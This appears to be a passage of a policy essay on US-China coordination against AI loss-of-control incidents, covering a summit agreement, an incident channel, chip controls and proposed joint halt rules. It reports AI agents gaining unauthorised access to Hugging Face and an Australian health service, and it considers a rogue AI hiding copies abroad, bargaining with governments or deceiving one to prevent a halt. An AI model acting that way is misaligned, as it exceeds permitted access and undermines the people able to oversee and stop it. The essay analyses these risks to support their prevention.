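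Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent went further, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

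The Chinese account mentions neither military AI nor the incident channel. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding, so it rests on one American official's description. Both governments may well accept it, but B's officers in the missile example could not cite it to prove that A's government had broken a rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how it would monitor compliance. A commander's approval of a whole campaign that software then conducts might count as human involvement.

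The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day, and the three issued a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reports that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries all published it, in versions that differ mainly in the order of names. Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) confirms the wording. The leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points, none of which concerns AI, cover United Nations reform, refined petroleum supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

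Ronald Reagan said in 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and the American and Soviet governments adopted the sentence in Geneva in 1985. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The declaration is a sign that rival governments can still agree on a text, but it is weak evidence of how any of them would act in a crisis.

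### What the incident channel still lacks

On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. He also said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public document explained who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one.

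Experts who spoke to VOA before the summit proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that governments might notify each other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought the two leaders should quickly be told about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

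The choice of trigger affects which incidents rivals would hear about. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Triolo's trigger would not cover the Australian case, because it happened in neither country, and Chan's might cover neither incident, because nobody reported serious physical harm. Yet this kind of early evidence could persuade a rival that the danger is real. With a broad trigger, rivals would receive more of it, though officials might stop reading alerts that arrived every week.

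A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other government, and probably hire technical staff for the purpose. A company that feared lawsuits or a halt to its research would have reason to delay reporting, and so would a government, since admitting that it had lost control of an AI would reveal its vulnerability to a rival.

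Governments have written such rules quickly before. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and Swedish engineers detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. Each member must name a contact point and keep it available at all times. Neighbours can measure radiation, which makes concealing an accident less tempting, but an AI that has copied itself abroad may leave no trace that other states can detect.

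### Cooperation beside chip controls

The United States has kept trying to slow Chinese AI development throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of them through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get with a licence was Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said they had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips.

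Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side in the AI talks. He sees no contradiction and argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Chip controls could help or hinder a coalition against a rogue AI. They leave China with less computing capacity for an AI to occupy, and enforcing the limits on remote access would push data centres to identify their customers, which would also help in a search for hidden copies of the AI. But the controls also leave China further behind, and Shulman expected lagging powers to be the most likely to make a deal for an AI's help. They also show China that the United States cares a lot about its own relative position, which moves both states down the first table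 towards the prisoner's dilemma.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can now support. Schweller would give at least as much weight to American politics. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, while Trump described the technology as "almost completely good". A political elite this divided would struggle to agree on emergency powers with China, at least until something frightened both sides.

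### Plans for a joint response

Most published plans cover what a government or company should do internally. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) treats the task as detecting a loss of control, alerting people with the authority to act, and containing the damage. This approach resembles planning for epidemics and nuclear accidents. It assumes that those who detect the problem will report it and that governments will share what they learn, so it depends more on honesty between governments than on joint forces.

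Michael Vermeer (2025), also at RAND, considered far more drastic measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He found serious problems with shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the earth, and releasing specialised software to hunt the AI. These measures would also require extraordinary trust. A government that detected a rival's missile could hardly risk waiting to find out whether it was aimed at the AI. Players in RAND's exercises wanted a back channel to China, but a nuclear launch like this would need China's agreement beforehand.

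Other plans aim to stop dangerous development before anyone loses control. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need to stop such work together, chiefly ways to locate AI chips, monitor their use and limit large training runs. The three also contributed to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that would bring superintelligence closer. Much of the draft concerns verification because it assumes that the two governments do not trust each other. It still assumes that they would admit inspectors and respond together to violations, and its designers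 concede that the political will does not yet exist.

Shared power to halt AI systems raises the further question of whose consent a halt should need. Suppose that in a real emergency each government has an 80% chance of recognising the danger in time, and that in an ordinary month each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the governments judge independently, the rules compare as follows:

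| Who can order a halt | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of a false halt in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Either government | 96% | 9.75% |
| Both together | 64% | 0.25% |

Letting either government order a halt alone would catch far more emergencies, but it would also let China stop American AI companies for commercial reasons, and let the United States do the same to Chinese ones. Requiring both governments to agree protects against that abuse, but a rogue AI could then easily prevent a halt, since it would only have to win over, deceive or frighten one of them.

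The governments could combine the rules by letting either one order a 48-hour halt, up to a few times a year, and requiring both to agree to extend it. This would limit the damage from an abusive halt. Two days might be enough to inspect a suspect data centre if the inspectors were already in the country and had permission to enter. Granting that permission would require more trust than any other part of the plan, because the sites worth inspecting would include those that each government most wants to hide from the other.
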